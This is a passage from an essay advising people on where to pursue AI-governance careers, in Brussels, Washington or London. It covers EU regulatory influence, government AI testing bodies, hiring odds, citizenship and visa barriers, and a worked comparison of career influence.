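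The US government has pushed back against European rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Chatham House says the EU has shifted from safety towards competitiveness partly because it fears an American backlash, and calls the Code "highly contested" and open to political pressure. Such threats could also weaken the de facto effect, because a company that expects the Commission to back down has less reason to pay for compliance anywhere.

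Chatham House is right that the de jure effect on frontier AI is small so far. If its judgment also covers the de facto effect, it is too pessimistic, since Chatham House itself acknowledges that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the Code. The evidence fits a modest effect on testing, documentation and security, where companies can do the work once for every market. The evidence would be much clearer if the Commission ordered a company to change a model and the company made the change worldwide. Until then, someone considering Brussels should count on influence over models sold in Europe and treat any wider effect as a possible bonus.

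### Other ways to influence foreign governments and companies

A regulator can rely on another regulator's findings without copying its laws. Anderljung suggested this to Levin, who compared it to how many countries' drug regulators apparently defer to the US Food and Drug Administration. If the AI Office found that a developer had not tested or secured a model properly, a smaller country could act on that finding without repeating the work. Technical staff in Brussels might then influence countries that never pass an AI law. But the AI Office has not yet published such a finding about a frontier model, and companies will want it to keep much of their information confidential.

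AISI already has some influence of this kind, although it has no legal powers. In 2024 it made Inspect, its software for testing AI models, available to anyone, so companies and foreign governments can run the same tests. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Such fixes can protect a model's users in every country, so a tester in London can have influence abroad without relying on the Brussels effect.

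Good relations with the companies may get AISI access to models sooner than legal powers would. AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026. The EU got access to the company's most powerful model only in September, after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Britain also brings companies together to make promises. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for responsible AI, after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on relations between Britain and the US, drafted the text. The principles are voluntary, so their value depends on whether anyone checks that the companies follow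 them.

The EU wants an international agreement on AI. It renewed its efforts after the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but said it would take time. Her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Three advocacy groups have also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

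The midterms make this only a little easier. Congress can pass American rules that fit well with Europe's, but the president conducts negotiations with other countries, and Trump remains in office until January 2029. Chatham House doubts that either leading AI power would accept enforceable limits, because the US can regulate its own companies if it wants to and China would not let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods. Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis. Officials in any of the three cities who had already worked out how to verify an agreement would then be very useful.

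### Would EU rules help China?

One argument Nicolas listed against working in Brussels is that EU rules could slow American developers more than Chinese ones. American companies earn more in Europe, while Chinese companies can rely on their home market, where EU law does not apply. If safety rules slow progress, China becomes more likely to build AGI first. Nicolas noted that the argument is strongest if AGI is easy to control, because who controls it then matters most. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would use AGI worse than American ones.

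People who think advanced AI will be hard to control have less reason to worry about this. For them, making an American lab slower and more careful may be worth losing some of its lead, since an uncontrolled system would be dangerous whoever built it. The loss should also be limited, because in the calculation above a company leaves the EU once compliance costs more than its European profit. The EU therefore cannot cost it much more than the value of that market. In the third row of the table, the company gives up €500 million a year in profit, which would hurt but would not stop it from training models for everyone else.

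The AI Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, although the AI Office would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business. The Act's security requirements may help the US keep its lead by making American models harder to steal, since a stolen model would save a Chinese lab years of work.

Another common reply is that the rules cost American companies little because they already do most of what the Code asks. That is probably true today, but it also means the rules have changed little so far. If the AI Office starts to demand expensive changes, it will have more effect on safety, but the objection will also become more serious. Whether those changes are worthwhile will then depend on how much each delay improves safety and how close Chinese developers are to American ones.

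## Who can get the jobs and what one more person changes

### How many people already do the work

The government teams that test frontier models are small. The AI Office unit that evaluates them had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AISI is much larger, and said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If AISI has stayed the same size, CAISI has at most about 80 people.

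ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's yearly budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million. By either estimate, Britain spends several times as much as the US on testing models that American companies build.

One more evaluator would add almost 3% to the AI Office unit and about 1% to AISI's technical staff. The AI Office also has legal powers that AISI lacks. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that its safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. Judging by staffing alone, Brussels appears to have the greatest shortage of people.

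Headcounts don't show how many of these people care about catastrophic risk, so writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have counted members of their own movement instead. A 2022 estimate put about five of them in EU AI governance. In February 2026, Commission staff who were urging others to apply guessed that about two dozen worked in the EU institutions, where the Commission alone has around 32,000 staff. These two figures can't be used to measure growth, because the first covers only AI governance and the second covers all subjects. The Commission staff believed that the UK civil service had a larger community but gave no number.

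The Commission staff thought an official's unit matters more than seniority because of how the Commission drafts laws. Units are its smallest divisions, and the unit responsible for a law works out the technical details, which ministers and commissioners rarely argue over. The staff wrote that a few officials have almost sole control over whole chapters of a draft law, or over tens of millions of euros a year. An official's first unit also affects which posts they can get later, so the staff advised applicants to talk to insiders before accepting an offer. These estimates come from insiders who wanted more colleagues, and nobody seems to have measured influence by unit.

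The claim that a recruit's impact is often entirely counterfactual is weakest for units that focus on AI safety. Early recruits to the AI Office's safety unit included a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a Google employee and a scientist from AISI, so the next-best candidate for a job there probably cares about AI safety too. The claim is more convincing for a unit that deals with trade or research funding, where AI risk comes up occasionally and nobody else may notice it.

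### Washington

Citizenship is the main barrier. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) employs only US citizens, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring, although one takes research associates through a National Academies programme. Congress is slightly more open. 80,000 Hours notes that permanent residents can hold some staff jobs there, but that these are even harder for them to get than for citizens.

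Many national security posts also require a security clearance, which can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that allow it, generally rules a person out. According to the anonymous 2020 guide for Europeans, dual citizenship or earlier work for another government could also cause problems. Starting in the Commission may therefore make it harder for a European to move to a US agency later.

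A foreigner needs permission to work in the US, usually through an H-1B visa, for which an employer must apply. In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 charge to new applications for workers outside the US, initially for twelve months. Few think tanks could pay that, so applicants need to check whether the charge still applies to them. It did not cover people already in the US who switched from a student visa, which made an American degree more attractive as a first step. The 2020 guide estimated that a European would need six to ten years to become a citizen, though marrying an American shortens the wait.

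Americans face a different problem because many of the best jobs depend on party. Political appointees almost always belong to the president's party and leave with him. Congressional jobs are also partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can associate a person with one party. Career civil servants stay when the president changes, but 80,000 Hours does not generally recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to an influential post takes so long.

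Technical staff are also vulnerable to political change. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires with little job protection, expected the new administration to fire them. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's article links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor resigned after a few months. Experience at a frontier AI company can therefore help someone get a government job but become a liability when the president changes.

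Turnover creates openings too. When the Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, they will choose every committee's majority staff, who usually have more influence than minority staff. Republicans who lose their jobs can move to think tanks or to contractors such as RAND, as people in Washington commonly do when their party is out of power. State governments are another option. 80,000 Hours considers them faster and less competitive than the federal government, though Congress could still override their AI laws.

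### Brussels

The Commission employs only EU citizens, so Brexit closed it to Britons who aren't also citizens of an EU country. Its permanent officials usually enter through a competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). The 2026 competition for graduates, called AD5 after the entry grade, required a degree of at least three years and two official EU languages, one at C1 (advanced) and another at B2 (upper intermediate). According to Informa-Giovani (2026), applicants needed no work experience. Those who pass go on a reserve list, from which the institutions may hire them.

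This list had 1,490 places, up from 147 in 2019, which looked generous at first. If about 25,000 people applied, roughly as many as in 2019, 6% would reach the list. The Commission staff guessed that only one in three people on it would get a job, making the overall chance 2%. But Euronews (2026) reported in February that 50,000 to 60,000 people would probably apply.

EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives a final figure of 174,727 applicants. That reduces the chance of reaching the list to about 0.85% (1,490 / 174,727), and the chance of a job to about 0.28%. Not everyone will take the tests, and if 120,000 do, which is near the low end of the forecast in EU Training's *EPSO’s AD5 Dilemma*, the chances rise to about 1.2% and 0.4%. In 2019, there were 147 places for 22,644 candidates, a 0.65% chance of reaching the list, and the Commission staff thought that most people on it were hired. An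 applicant in 2026 may therefore be less likely to get a job than one in 2019, despite ten times as many places.

These averages include many people who barely prepare, so a strong candidate has better odds. Nationality may also matter, because the Commission's hiring rules favour under-represented countries, according to Euronews' *EPSO* (2026). Italy supplied 79,343 applicants, almost seven times as many as Germany, which has more people, while Denmark supplied only 987. Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) found little interest among German, Dutch and Nordic graduates. A Dane who reaches the list may therefore have an advantage over an Italian with similar results.

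Applications to the competition for permanent officials closed in March 2026, and the previous one was seven years earlier. Temporary and contract posts are therefore a better option for anyone choosing a city now. The Commission fills these for particular jobs, usually for no more than six years. The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. A contract can also lead to a permanent post, because the Commission holds competitions for its own staff. One in 2026 had 100 places, according to EU Training, a company that prepares candidates for EU exams.

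The AI Office has had trouble filling its posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had just over 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. Lawmaker Michael McNamara called such salaries good for almost any other sector but uncompetitive for AI experts, who can earn many times more at a frontier company. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Pressure to balance 27 nationalities slowed hiring further.

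The regulator now has a lead scientific adviser, but 36 evaluators are still few for checking the work of companies with thousands of employees. The shortage of candidates helps a European engineer who is willing to live in Brussels on a public salary. It helps a policy generalist much less, because 174,727 people have just sought that kind of job.

### London

AISI is the easiest of the three testing bodies for a foreigner with technical skills to join. According to AISI's *Careers*, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, permanent residence or the settled status that Britain gave to EU citizens already living there. A Canadian therefore meets the nationality rule for a policy job, while a French graduate who has never lived in Britain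 generally does not.

Not every role requires vetting, but it can exclude people who meet the nationality rule. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten or more. Some posts elsewhere in government, including those in the diplomatic and intelligence services, are open only to British nationals.

AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which lets it exceed normal civil service pay. Its 2025 advertisements offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 in total. It also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. AISI grew faster than the AI Office partly because of its higher pay, its openness to foreigners and its starting budget of £100 million, which was more than double the AI Office's. But its careers page currently lists no technical vacancies.

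### Routes outside government

Think tanks and company policy teams have no citizenship rules of their own, but their staff still need the right to work. 80,000 Hours recommends junior think tank jobs in Washington to people who want to enter government later, because these jobs let them publish, build expertise and meet officials. A foreigner may have to build their whole career outside government unless they become a citizen. Policy jobs at the leading AI companies are harder to get and often require technical knowledge, clear writing and some policy experience. Several of these companies have offices in Europe, so Europeans can apply without moving to the US.

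Fellowships give newcomers a shorter trial. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in US agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Talos also arranges placements for the Europeans it trains. GovAI runs a full-time, three-month fellowship, and a record 74 people took part in 2025, when it had groups in both Washington and London for the first time. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI among the places where alumni of its programmes went next. GovAI chose which successes to mention, so an applicant can learn little about the odds from them. Still, a person can use three months in Washington to find out whether they like its culture of networking and status before spending years on a visa.

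### How much more influential must a US job be?

The French lawyer in the earlier example put her chance of an influential role at 20% in Brussels and 2% in Washington. She ignored time. Suppose that she could start in Brussels after one year but would need eight to become a US citizen and enter the federal government. She could also try for a Washington think tank, with a 10% chance and a two-year wait. If influence is constant from the day she starts, Washington is better only when a job there has more influence per year than one in Brussels by at least this factor:

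*(chance in Brussels ÷ chance in Washington) × (years left after starting in Brussels ÷ years left after starting in Washington)*

The table gives the result for three guesses about how long government decisions can still change the outcome of advanced AI. All the inputs are invented.

| Years in which decisions still matter | US government job | Washington think tank job |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 times | 2.1 times |
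| 10 | 45 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 | Never worthwhile | 2.7 times |

She thought Washington had five times the leverage of Brussels, far short of 15.8. The comparison is closer for the think tank. If a researcher there shifts half as large a share of decisions as an official in Brussels, the job has 2.5 times the influence, which is enough with ten or twenty years left but not with five. These margins are much smaller than the errors in her guesses, so she should not base her choice on them.

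The result depends most on her 20% chance of getting a job in Brussels. If the EPSO competition were her only way in, 20% would be far too high. At 2%, the think tank would be the better choice in every row, even if the job there had only a third of the influence of one in Brussels. She should find out which contract posts and think tank jobs she could realistically get before comparing the power of the two governments.

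Plans that begin with a long wait suffer most if AI timelines are short. Someone who needs eight years to become a US citizen can use them well at a think tank, but then she should choose Washington for the think tank work and treat a government job as a bonus. An American doesn't have to wait for citizenship and can apply to a congressional office at once. Brussels involves a wait too, because hiring is slow. People who applied to EPSO in March 2026 were still taking the first tests in November.

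### Fit, location and the option to move

A young man with British and American citizenship asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether he should leave Britain for a policy career in the US. He had never registered for the US military draft, which made him ineligible for many federal jobs. One commenter, who knew several British civil servants, doubted that the difference between similar roles in the two countries would outweigh personal fit and the chance of getting the role. Most of a career's impact comes late, the commenter argued, so a move that makes someone give up early loses most of that impact. The commenter still thought that people who are young, single and happy to move should compare countries. Another, who had spent six years in the US government before moving to a British university, agreed that fit and opportunity probably come first. All else being equal, he favoured the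 US because other governments at least consider what it does.

The gap between countries is wider for frontier AI than for policy in general, because the US has jurisdiction over most of the companies, and this strengthens the case for moving. Short timelines also weaken the point about late careers, since someone who expects the main decisions within ten years cannot wait until fifty to become influential. Fit still matters on that schedule, because someone who writes well in the local language and enjoys the local politics will earn trust sooner.

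Technical skills transfer most easily between the cities. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office, and at least two people went the other way in 2025. Testing models for dangerous abilities is much the same work in either place. Changing jobs within a country is also easier in some countries than in others. Americans often alternate between government and think tanks, whereas in Germany, according to the 2020 guide, civil servants usually stay for life and few people switch.

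An EU citizen with technical skills can therefore start in London or Brussels and still move to the other later. A policy generalist has more to lose by starting in the wrong place, because their contacts are less useful in another city, and so has more reason to try a fellowship first.
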